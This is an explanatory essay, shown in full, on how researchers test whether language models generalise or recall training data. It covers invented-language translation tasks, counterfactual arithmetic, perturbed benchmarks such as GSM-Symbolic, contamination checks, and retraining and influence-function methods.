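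The preprint reports that a copying mistake made two of the three prompt versions in the mention condition identical, so the results depend more on one wording than the researchers intended. They have rerun the condition with three different versions and will analyse the new results in part two. The error is unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-4o's.

### An extra verb that doesn't belong

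The doubled-verb task uses English, except that every clause has a second verb next to the usual one. One of the two verbs is irrelevant to the meaning and ends in -qw. The researchers wrote a plain version of this rule and a strict one, which adds that the extra verb should feel random and that the two verbs should not be closely related, synonyms or opposites.

Verbs that appear close together in English usually have something to do with each other, so the strict rule goes against a strong regularity. The researchers measured relatedness by turning each verb into a list of numbers, as fastText does, and computing the cosine similarity of the two lists:

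cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

A value near 1 means that people use the two words in very similar ways, and a value near 0 means that their uses are unrelated.

| Setting | Median similarity, plain rule | Median similarity, strict rule | Marked pairs, plain rule | Marked pairs, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.23 | 1,085 | 594 |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1,285 | 1,186 |
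| Qwen, thinking | 0.91 | 0.17 | 1,209 | 1,045 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1,079 | 1,178 |
| Llama (base model) | 0.87 | 0.34 | 68 | 131 |

Under the plain rule, models mostly added a near-synonym of the other verb. This is a poor way to make a verb irrelevant, but we would expect it if familiar combinations governed the choice. The strict rule changed the choice in all five settings, including Llama, which had no post-training. However, fifty stories of 20 sentences should contain at least 1,000 marked verbs, and by that measure Llama seldom followed either rule. GPT-4o followed the strict rule much less often than the plain one.

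These results are harder to explain by copying than the stories are, because the prompts contain no list of verbs to copy from. The models had to find verbs that were unlike the ones the sentence called for. Word statistics could still explain the results if "random" often appears near strings of unrelated words, because its presence in the prompt might then weaken the usual links between neighbouring verbs. The tester can check this with a third version that contains the same words but reverses the request, so that the verbs *should* be closely related and not feel random. If the presence of "random" caused the drop in similarity, similarity should drop in this version too.

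The scoring is also generous, because it checks that a verb with -qw has another verb nearby but not that the marked verb is the irrelevant one. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which puts the ending on the relevant verb. Qwen with thinking turned off wrote "togetherqw", and Llama sometimes added the ending to nouns and adverbs. So the experiment gives good evidence that the models responded to a request about how words relate in meaning, but weaker evidence that they had learned the grammar.

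### Translation with an answer key

The translation tasks have correct answers, which makes success easier to recognise. In one of them, the researchers describe languages A and B and ask for a translation from A to B. The source text is "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw." The prompt explains that this means Mary spoke to her mother and her mother smiled. Translating it takes three kinds of change:

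- Language A puts the verb last, and language B puts it between subject and object.
- The ending -qw marks the past in A but the future in B. The past in B is -jx, which marks the present in A.
- Language B describes relatives by a metaphor of time. Someone's mother is "she-before" that person, which gives *px* (she) + *mqi* (before) + Mary.

The answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx." Zimmerman and colleagues write that they give no example outputs. This is almost true here, but the prompt includes one complete family term in language B, for John's grandfather.

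The other task uses digits and punctuation marks. The prompt spells out the numbers as words, so the answer shares no characters with the prompt. The English sentences are "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad."

| English | Parts | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Her | pronoun, female, possession | 354 |
| mother's | male parent, female, possession | 756 |
| cat | cat | 8 |
| was happy | to be, past, positive emotion | 95! |
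| His | pronoun, possession | 34 |
| cat's | cat, possession | 86 |
| father | male parent | 7 |
| was sad | to be, past, negative emotion | 95# |

Zeros replace the spaces and a dash ends each sentence, so the answer is 354075608095!-3408607095#-. The digit 5 marks both female gender and past tense. The digit 4 marks possession on a pronoun, and 6 marks it on any other word.

The researchers applied the same cosine formula to short character sequences to measure how close each output came to the answer, then compared the results with those of random strings.

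| Setting | Median similarity to answer, letters | Median similarity to answer, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| OLMo | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama (base model) | 0.39 | 0 |
| Random strings | 0 | 0 |

All five settings beat random strings on the letter task, but this is a very low standard. The answer contains "Mary" and most of the two verbs, and so does the source text. Suppose a program simply copies the source. Counting three-letter sequences within words and ignoring hyphens, full stops and capitals, the copy and the answer have a similarity of

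24 / √(48 × 56) ≈ 0.46

This figure depends on sequence length, so it may not be exactly comparable with the table. Still, it is higher than the medians for OLMo and Llama, and some outputs from Llama and GPT-4o were unchanged copies of the source. The copied source is therefore a much better baseline than a random string. On this evidence, only GPT-4o and the two Qwen settings probably did more than copy.

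Copying the source doesn't work on the digit task, where OLMo and Llama scored no better than random strings of suitable characters. But Qwen in thinking mode sometimes got the whole answer right. About four of the 50 outputs printed in the preprint match the key exactly. A random string of 26 characters chosen from the eleven symbols in the answer would match about once in 10²⁷ attempts, so luck can't explain even one match. On the letter task, about one output matched exactly, but more than a dozen others were missing only the k at the end of *gjyqazk*.

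Exact matching probably undercounts the successes on the digit task. The prompt attaches the exclamation mark directly to the verb stem, which suggests 9!5 at least as strongly as the 95! in the answer key. Three more of Qwen's outputs use the 9!5 order consistently and are correct apart from a stray space.

Copying from the prompt can't fully explain the exact answers, but Qwen may still have copied from text it wrote itself. In thinking mode, it can write "Her = 354" while it reasons and copy the code into its answer later. The same weights did far worse without thinking, so the written steps seem essential. But Qwen still had to work out the codes before copying them, because nothing in the prompt directly links "her" to 354.

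A learned template could explain Qwen's answers. Puzzle books and web pages contain many codes in which the solver splits a message into parts, looks up each part and joins the results. If Qwen learned this procedure from them, it could apply it to a new key. The template and concept accounts therefore predict the same answers. But Zimmerman and colleagues argue only against the narrower claim that associations between symbols are enough, and the digit task is good evidence against that claim.

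The evidence is narrow because each translation task uses only one source text. A tester could easily add others, such as "His mother was happy", which should become "34075095!-". Translating digits back into English would test whether the model can also apply the rules in reverse.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

The researchers used infini-gram to search eight public corpora for 19 strings. Seventeen came from the prompts and answers or paraphrased them, and two were general phrases included for comparison. Of the 17, only a paraphrase of the rule that 0 stands for a space appeared, at most four times in any corpus. The matches they inspected came from a manual for embroidery software and a forum post about email links, which have nothing to do with an invented language.

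They also used infini-gram to predict the next token of a correct translation from corpus counts alone. For 11 of the 12 variants, no corpus gave the highest probability to a token from the right answer. In the remaining variant, a token from the answer did rank highest, but it did not match the answer's beginning. This confirms that counting exact sequences can't do the task. It is a limited test of the word-statistics account, because the sequences are so rare that infini-gram can match only a very short piece of the prompt, in one case just the word "Mary".

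The searches make it unlikely that the exact answers were in the training data, but they are much less informative about whether similar tasks were. The other general search, for "constructed language" or its common abbreviation "conlang", found about 421,000 matches in OLMo-2's corpus alone. Those pages must include many descriptions of invented grammars, probably with translated sentences. A model could learn a template from them even if none resembles these particular rules.

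For most of the models, the corpora were also only substitutes for the actual training data. The researchers could directly search the training text of only one model, OLMo, which failed the digit task. The exact answers came from Qwen, whose training data isn't public. The researchers also mention another possible leak, because ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks later during their early trials. They think it very unlikely that any of this material reached the models before the main experiment, but they can't rule it out.

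### A learned habit of following instructions

Post-training rewards models for doing what a prompt asks, so a sceptic may say that these tests only show that models have learned to follow instructions. The Llama results give this some support, since Llama was the only base model in the study and also the weakest. It sometimes repeated the instructions or produced what looked like a grading rubric. This is unsurprising in a base model, because a page that begins by describing a language doesn't always continue with a story in that language.

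Zimmerman and colleagues reply that following instructions and forming abstractions are compatible explanations. An obedient person still can't carry out an instruction in a language they don't know. Similarly, a model's habit of following instructions may explain why it attempts the task, but something else must determine that "mother's" becomes 756. This is a good reply to anyone who offers the habit as a complete explanation.

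It is less effective when the required action is simple. In the story test, the habit could be to recognise a request for a new language and copy the listed pairs. The instruction would then only select between two familiar kinds of behaviour. The doubled-verb task requires more, and the digit task much more, because its output depends on about 17 separate details of the prompt.

To find out what post-training contributes, a tester should compare the base and post-trained versions of the same model. Llama and the other models in the study differ in too many other ways, including size and training data, for comparisons between them to isolate its effect. The comparison is possible with OLMo, but the researchers tried its base version only in preliminary tests and didn't include it in the main experiment. Starting the prompt with a few solved tasks that use different rules would show a base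 model what sort of text should come next without giving it the answer.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

A related test uses a real language with very little text online. The tester puts a grammar book for the language into the prompt and asks the model to translate. Such a language has much richer rules than a quickly invented one, and its native speakers have settled what counts as correct. But a grammar book also contains many translated sentences, and a model might imitate those and ignore the explanations.

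*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) describes a way to separate the effect of examples from the effect of explanations. The researchers divided a grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language, by hand into explanatory text and examples (translations and word pairs), so that they could give a model either part and compare its translations. One example is "bal se sor=at na ma se nan=i koyet", which means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." A model given only this sentence and a word list can replace *sor* (fish) with another noun and copy the rest. To mark the object in a sentence with a different structure, it needs either more examples or the explanation that *=at* marks objects.

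If a model translates as well from the examples alone as from the whole book, the explanations did not help, and the model could be filling in templates. If adding the explanations helps with constructions that no example contains, the model must have used the explanations' meaning. The preprint on invented languages avoids most of this difficulty by giving almost no examples. But the researchers have also prepared a version of the letter task with a sample translation, and its results could show how much a single example helps.

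*Back to School* (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, whole grammar books of roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, together with dictionary entries and example sentences. It then repeated every experiment without the grammar book. The comparison shows how much the book adds to the other material, but not which part of the book helped, because grammar books contain their own examples.

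### Building a test of this kind

Suppose a tester invents two languages, Tavi and Roko. In Tavi, the ending -mub marks the past and -sef marks the future. In Roko, the meanings are swapped. The tester gives the model this description and asks for the past of "walk" in Tavi, in Roko or in English, so the three prompts differ by one word. In a fourth prompt, the tester gives the rule for Roko in an unusual form, such as a letter from a traveller who complains that people there put -sef on anything that is already over.

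| Account | Tavi | Roko | English | Roko, from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the ending next to "past" | walkmub | walkmub | walkmub | depends on the letter |
| Word statistics | walked, or the ending that nearby words favour | the same as in Tavi | walked | depends on the words in the letter |
| Template: find the language, then apply its rule | walkmub | walksef | walked | walksef, but less often |
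| Concept | walkmub | walksef | walked | walksef |

The English prompt is the mention condition. The Tavi and Roko prompts contain the same description, so the presence of the endings can't explain a difference between the answers. The full test could go as follows.

1. Write a short program that produces the endings, the names of the languages and the correct answers at random. Use new ones for every item, so that answers from earlier runs can't help. For the same reason, don't publish the items before the test.
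2. Vary the rules as well as the endings. Some items might mark possession or the number of objects, and others might change the order of words. If every item is about tense, the result will apply only to tense.
3. Produce answers with some very simple programs, such as one that copies the source and one that picks the ending closest to the key word. Score these by the same method as the model. If one of them does well, redesign the items.
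4. As with the proverb pairs, count a pair of prompts as passed only if the model gets both languages right. A model that chose between the two endings at random would pass 20 or more pairs out of 40 in fewer than one attempt in a thousand.
5. Run everything with and without written reasoning. With an open-weight model, include the base version, and begin its prompts with solved items that use other rules.
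6. Replace the invented endings with English ones in new roles, so that -ed marks the future, for instance. Familiar usage now works directly against the rule. If the model's accuracy drops, the drop measures how strongly familiar usage affects it. With access to token probabilities, the tester can also compare the odds of the two endings between languages, as with "hide" and "play" in the proverb.

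## Changing familiar problems and using new ones

Tests in an invented language avoid familiar material, but most claims about what models can do rest on exams and benchmarks, many of which have been on the web for years. A tester can change these problems and ask them again to find out how much of a model's score depends on familiar material. A matched variant keeps a problem's structure and difficulty but removes the familiar wording, names or answer. If the model does worse on the variants, it may have relied on its memory of the originals, or the variants may be harder for other reasons.

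### Separating memory from difficulty

A control group helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that a model answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 72% of the variants. People who have never seen either version score 90% and 80%. Their scores suggest that the variants are 10 points harder, so

excess drop = (90 − 72) − (90 − 80) = 8 points

Without the control group, the tester might have attributed all 18 points to memory. The 72% also matters, because a model that had only memorised the original answers would get almost none of the variants right.

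The 8 points could still be luck. If each of the four scores comes from n independent answers, the standard error of the excess is

√(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

where the sum runs over the four scores p. With 100 answers per score this is about 7.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from −6 to 22. The tester can't rule out that memory made no difference. With 1,000 answers per score, the interval narrows to about 3 to 13. However, ten variants of each of 100 problems don't count as 1,000 independent questions, since a model that can't solve a problem will often fail all ten versions.

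The control group also has to suit the change. If the variants use an unusual number system, people will do worse partly because they have practised the usual one. Subtracting their drop from the model's then removes some of the effect of familiarity as well as difficulty, and what remains measures only how much more the model depends on practice than people do. The model and the control group should also have similar starting scores, because a ten-point fall from 95% to 85% triples the number of errors, while one from 50% to 40% raises it by a fifth.

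### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a usual rule of each task but kept the general procedure. They built 11 of these "counterfactual" tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and guitar chords for unusually tuned strings. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all now several generations old.

Their simplest task was two-digit addition in different bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 25 and 37, a solver adds 5 and 7, which makes twelve, or one nine and three. The solver writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63. Someone who ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would get 62. Sums without a carry have the same answer in both bases, so they can't show which procedure the model used.

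A model might fail just because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easier check for each task. For addition, they gave the model a number and asked for the next whole number. In base 9, for example, 30 comes after 28. GPT-4 passed 90% of these checks in base 9. The table gives its accuracy on the sums.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
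|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because its sums have more digits on average. But GPT-4 did much better in base 8, where sums are longer still. Base 8 is common in computing and base 9 isn't, so familiarity explains the results better than difficulty does, as it did for the shift ciphers. This supports the template account, in which a model learns a procedure in certain settings and applies it less reliably in others.

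The results in the last column limit that conclusion. Seeing sixteen worked sums raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, even though those sums don't contain the answers to other sums. The gap to base 10 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. So GPT-4 originally failed mostly because it didn't use a procedure that it could carry out once it had seen examples. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist, having found that models which did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the changed ones. They had no human control group, and only suggest that people would manage the changed tasks if they had enough time.

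*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) later reported the same kind of drop in small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the rules in the question contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". "Consistently" seems too strong, because a model that always recited would fail every question whose answer the new rule changed.

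### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They tested 25 models on the 100 originals and the 5,000 variants. They also made a harder set, called NoOp, by adding a statement that looks relevant but shouldn't change the answer.

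| Model | Originals | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Their result was one of the most widely cited in favour of the recombination claim. The first two columns support that claim less than the third does. GPT-4o and Llama3-8b-instruct did no worse on the variants than on the original problems, so whatever they had memorised, they didn't need the original names and numbers.

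For the other models, critics questioned the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact when they compared it with the scores on the 50 sets of variants. That score came from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, used the work as a case study in how such results can mislead. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't adopt those assumptions.

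Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models. They used a regression that gives every template its own baseline difficulty, so that 50 versions of one hard problem don't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

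γ = Σ log n

A question containing 44 and 58 has γ = 1.64 + 1.76 ≈ 3.4. If the numbers are 144 and 258, γ is about 4.6. The full regression is

log odds of a correct answer = template baseline + b₁ × variant + b₂ × γ

where "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. If b₁ is significant without γ but not with it, larger numbers could explain the drop. According to Długosz and colleagues, this was so in half of the cases that had remained significant. In addition, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a worked solution.

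The true drops may still have been above zero, since 100 originals are too few to detect small ones. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than they typically did on the variants. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly all the models would score higher on them, including any that had never seen GSM8K.

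### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant statements had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. If the template account is right, subtracting a number just because the text mentions it is a typical error.

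A solver could also read the statement as a hint. Numbers in school problems usually have a purpose, so a solver might reasonably guess that Oliver doesn't want the small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, tested this explanation in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Across the full set, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

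Many of the added statements were relevant to the answer. According to one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. GPT-5.5 checked the questions and classified only 117 of the added statements as irrelevant. On the questions with those statements, accuracy was at most 2 points lower than without an added statement, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

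With 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of two or three points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's original 32. The filter is a bigger problem, because if GPT-5.5 finds the same statements confusing as the tested models do, it will remove exactly the questions they fail, whether or not a person would find them ambiguous. A second check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the statements, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, so the two models often disagreed, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Having people solve the questions would settle this better, because if they also subtract the small kiwis, the error is weak evidence that models differ from people.

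Another test suggests that stronger models mostly no longer have this weakness. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the text contained distracting material.

### The Apollo programme with invented names

School arithmetic needs few facts, so it can't show how much a model relies on what it knows about the world. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied the template method to the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme. They wrote 12 questions about each text, then made ten fictitious versions of it by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so if a text mentioned fourteen casualties, of whom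 nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also had to add up. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names didn't already exist.

The factual and fictitious questions come in pairs with the same structure, whereas an earlier benchmark used different texts and questions for its two sets. Tighidet and colleagues point out that the difference in texts and questions alone could explain the whole gap reported on that benchmark.

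All nine models did better on the factual texts. The overall gap ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points, and the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The abstract's figure of 15.7 comes from one small model on one type of question. On questions that require reasoning and have a different answer in each version, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. This loss was significant for all nine models and was no smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

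These results are evidence against the strong view that models copy their answers, because a model that relied on remembered facts couldn't have reached 92% accuracy on questions about people who don't exist. They also show that familiarity helps even good models a little.

Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether the models had ignored the text and recalled the factual answer. Among wrong answers to the reasoning questions about fictitious texts, only 1.0% to 3.2% repeated the answer from the real article. They conclude, correctly, that direct recall isn't the main cause of these failures. But memory could still explain much of the gap between factual and fictitious texts by preventing errors on the factual ones. As an invented example, suppose a model misreads 8% of both kinds of text, but remembers the right answer for half of the factual texts it misreads. It will make errors on 4%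 of factual texts and 8% of fictitious ones, without ever giving a real-world answer to a fictitious question.

Knowledge from training did interfere when the texts mixed real and invented details. As the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered. An astronaut's invented birthday conflicts with what the model has learned only if the astronaut is real.

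More written reasoning didn't remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort. In the river comparisons, by contrast, written reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of popularity in the larger models. The main experiments didn't include people. Readers who know about Apollo would probably also make fewer mistakes on the real article, so the gap doesn't show that models depend on familiar facts more than people do.

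### Disguising a language

In linguistics olympiads, contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes LingOly, a 2024 benchmark of 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles in the UK competition. Most of the languages are extinct or have little text online, but according to *Think Fast* (2026), a few are as common as Italian, and a model that knows Italian doesn't need the examples.

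LingOly-TOO disguises the languages in its puzzles by changing their spelling. The changes have to preserve each puzzle's logic, so experts design them for each language.

In Turkish, "house" is *ev* and "houses" is *evler*, while "book" is *kitap* and "books" is *kitaplar*. The plural ending contains an e or an a to match the vowel before it. Disguising the words by swapping letters at random could turn a vowel into a consonant and destroy this rule. If the disguise changes only consonants, the words might become *ed*, *edmes*, *binaf* and *binafmas*. A solver can still find the rule, but knowing the Turkish words no longer gives the answer.

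*Think Fast* states that the disguise removes any benefit from memorisation, but this is true only of memorised words and answers, because the grammar stays the same. A model that has learned how vowels match in Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian could recognise the pattern under the new spelling and fill it in. Success on the disguised puzzles is therefore evidence against copying, but it doesn't rule out that the model is filling in a learned template.

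As a further check, *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes single examples from olympiad puzzles and records which questions depend on them. In a Turkish puzzle, for example, if a model still gives the right plural of "book" after the only examples with an "a" in the plural ending are removed, it must have guessed or used outside knowledge. If it succeeds in undisguised Turkish but not in the disguised version, outside knowledge is much more likely than a guess.

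### Signs that a benchmark has leaked

When a tester has no matched variants, small changes that look accidental can help. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, damaged the inputs to eight code-writing models in steps so small that a person would ignore them. They measured performance at each step and took the largest fall between neighbouring steps as the model's sensitivity. If performance goes 0.80, 0.78, 0.30, 0.28 (invented figures), the sensitivity is 0.48. They expect memorised material to produce one abrupt fall, because the damaged text no longer triggers the memory. As an illustration, they show that GPT-4o's completions worsen abruptly for a Shakespeare poem and gradually for a BBC text too recent to be in its training data.

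As the method predicts, the model StarCoder had a high sensitivity, 0.8, on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training data. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, the models' sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise. They also warn that high sensitivity can come from a lack of knowledge instead of memorisation. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that fails at every step has no performance to lose.

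The bug reports and repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models repair real bugs in open-source Python programs, were public before developers trained most of the models tested on it. In 2025, Liang and colleagues gave models only the bug report, without the program, and asked which file needed changing. The best score was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on bugs from programs outside the benchmark. Some of the 23-point difference may reflect general familiarity with famous programs, since a model trained on many discussions of a program may be able to name the right file without having been trained on the particular repair. Either way, a high score on this benchmark doesn't show how well a model would repair a program that nobody has written about.

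### Problems newer than the training data

The simplest protection against leaks is to use a problem that nobody had published before the model's training ended. The tester has to turn off web search and record which version of the model answered, because a company may add newer data in a later round of training. Writing new problems and keeping them private also works. GSM1K, for example, is a private set of new school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K.

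Human contestants can serve as a control group when a model is tested on new competition problems. They haven't seen the problems beforehand, so their scores mostly reflect difficulty. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on a competition's problems from before its training cutoff and 65% on those from after it, while contestants average 60% and 55%. The newer problems seem to be 5 points harder, which leaves 10 points of the model's drop that difficulty doesn't explain. But competition problems often reuse older ideas. If the model solves a new inequality with a standard substitution, it hasn't recalled that solution, though it may have filled in a template learned from many others.

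Unfamiliar environments make templates harder to use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and observing what changes. A model that wins an unpublished game can't have memorised its solution, but it may still have used general habits from other games, as people do, such as looking for a key when a door won't open.

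A mathematical problem can stay on a list of open problems long after someone has solved it, so even these problems, whose answers nobody is supposed to know, may not be new to a model. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that his site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. This was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could solve an open problem.

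In that case, the model had cited its sources. A model that answers without a search could reproduce an argument from an obscure paper without citing it, and its output might give no sign that the argument was old. A computer can check that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so specialists have to search for earlier versions, which may be in another language, use different terms or appear as a minor step in a paper on another subject. The longer they search without finding one, the less likely it is that the model recalled the proof.

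If the solution is new, the model can't have copied it whole, but it may have applied a known method to new contents, and specialists can often identify the method. Such a solution still counts against the "optimization-artifact" version of the parrot claim, as Manheim argues, since everyone else who knew the same methods had either failed to solve the problem or overlooked it. However, a powerful set of templates would also produce proofs assembled from standard steps, and most human proofs consist largely of such steps. Under Gilestro's constraints, a sceptic who calls the model's proof mere recombination has to judge those human proofs by the same criterion.

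## Changing the training data and watching what changes

Testing a model on a new problem can show that it did more than recall an answer, but not which training texts taught it to solve the problem. Searching and counting only suggest candidates. Suppose a model knows the capitals of only those countries whose names often appear near their capitals. These pairings may have taught it the capitals, but well-known countries also feature in more maps, quizzes and travel guides, any of which could be responsible. To test the pairings, a researcher can remove them, keep everything else the same and train the model again. If accuracy falls by more than the usual variation between runs, the pairings mattered. Chan and colleagues tested a cause this way in their experiment that evened out country mentions.

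Researchers use three main methods.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data and retrain | The training data, and saved checkpoints unless the run starts from scratch | At least one training run for each version of the data, and several to measure chance variation |
| Estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining | Weights and training data | For a single question, scoring the whole corpus takes about as much computing as pretraining, so researchers score a sample |
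| Fine-tune on new material | Open weights, or a closed model whose developer offers fine-tuning | Usually some thousands of short examples and modest computing |

### Removing documents and training again

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for the first method. The researcher chooses test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, then looks for documents in one stretch of the training data that might have caused it. The researcher changes those documents, keeps all the others in the same order, and resumes training from the checkpoint just before that stretch. The resulting model is then compared with the original.

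They tried the recipe on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, starting with facts such as Paris being the capital of France. They picked facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right until a later one, which excludes most lucky guesses. In one version of the data, they replaced every document that contained both names in the fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents). In another, they replaced every document that contained either name (17.3% to 43.7%). They trained on each version five times, because even identical training runs gave slightly different models.

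Removing the documents with both names lowered accuracy, so these pairings help a model learn facts. But accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Removing every document with either name stopped the model learning these facts at all, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. All the accounts predict that a model will learn little about a country it never encounters, so this result doesn't help to choose between them.

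The models still knew some facts after the first removal. They might have worked these out from separate documents, or learned them from pairings earlier in training, which Nadkarni and colleagues had left in place. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed such pairings from an entire corpus. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times. It knew roughly 660. For the facts it knew, they then removed the sentences that paired the two names, along with many that contained only one, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model missed 261 of those facts but still knew roughly 400.

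Earlier pairings can't explain these 400, although the filter may have missed some spellings of the names. The model may also have drawn on related facts, or on which answers are common. The count of facts is more informative than overall accuracy, which fell by only 3.2 points because the second model also got some facts right that the first had missed. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the text, the second model can correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

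Nadkarni and colleagues also applied their recipe to gender bias. In a sentence like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a biased model interprets "she" based on which profession it associates with women. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned the relevant professions, and the bias shrank in both models. This is good evidence that an association between words in the training data caused part of the bias. It doesn't show whether the models had learned only that association or a general belief about who does which job, because the bias would shrink in either case.

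Quiz questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used BM25 and a neural search engine to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. On SciQ science questions, replacing the BM25 documents reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%, and replacing the neural engine's documents reduced it to 59.4%. On the broader MMLU questions, the same model's accuracy fell less, from 89.8% to 76.0% and 86.0% respectively. Every experiment changed a short stretch of early training, 150 to 500 steps long, so the figures may not apply to finished models.

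### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining becomes impractical when the question is about single documents, because a large corpus contains billions of them. In one check, *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 text sequences one at a time from a set of 1,024 and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model.

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document were missing, using only the finished model. As Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write it, the estimate for document i is

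f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- θ is the list of the model's weights, and θ₋ᵢ is the list it would have had without document i.
- f is a number that describes the behaviour, usually the penalty −log(p) for a particular answer. A positive result then means that the answer would be less likely without the document, so the document helped.
- N is the number of documents.
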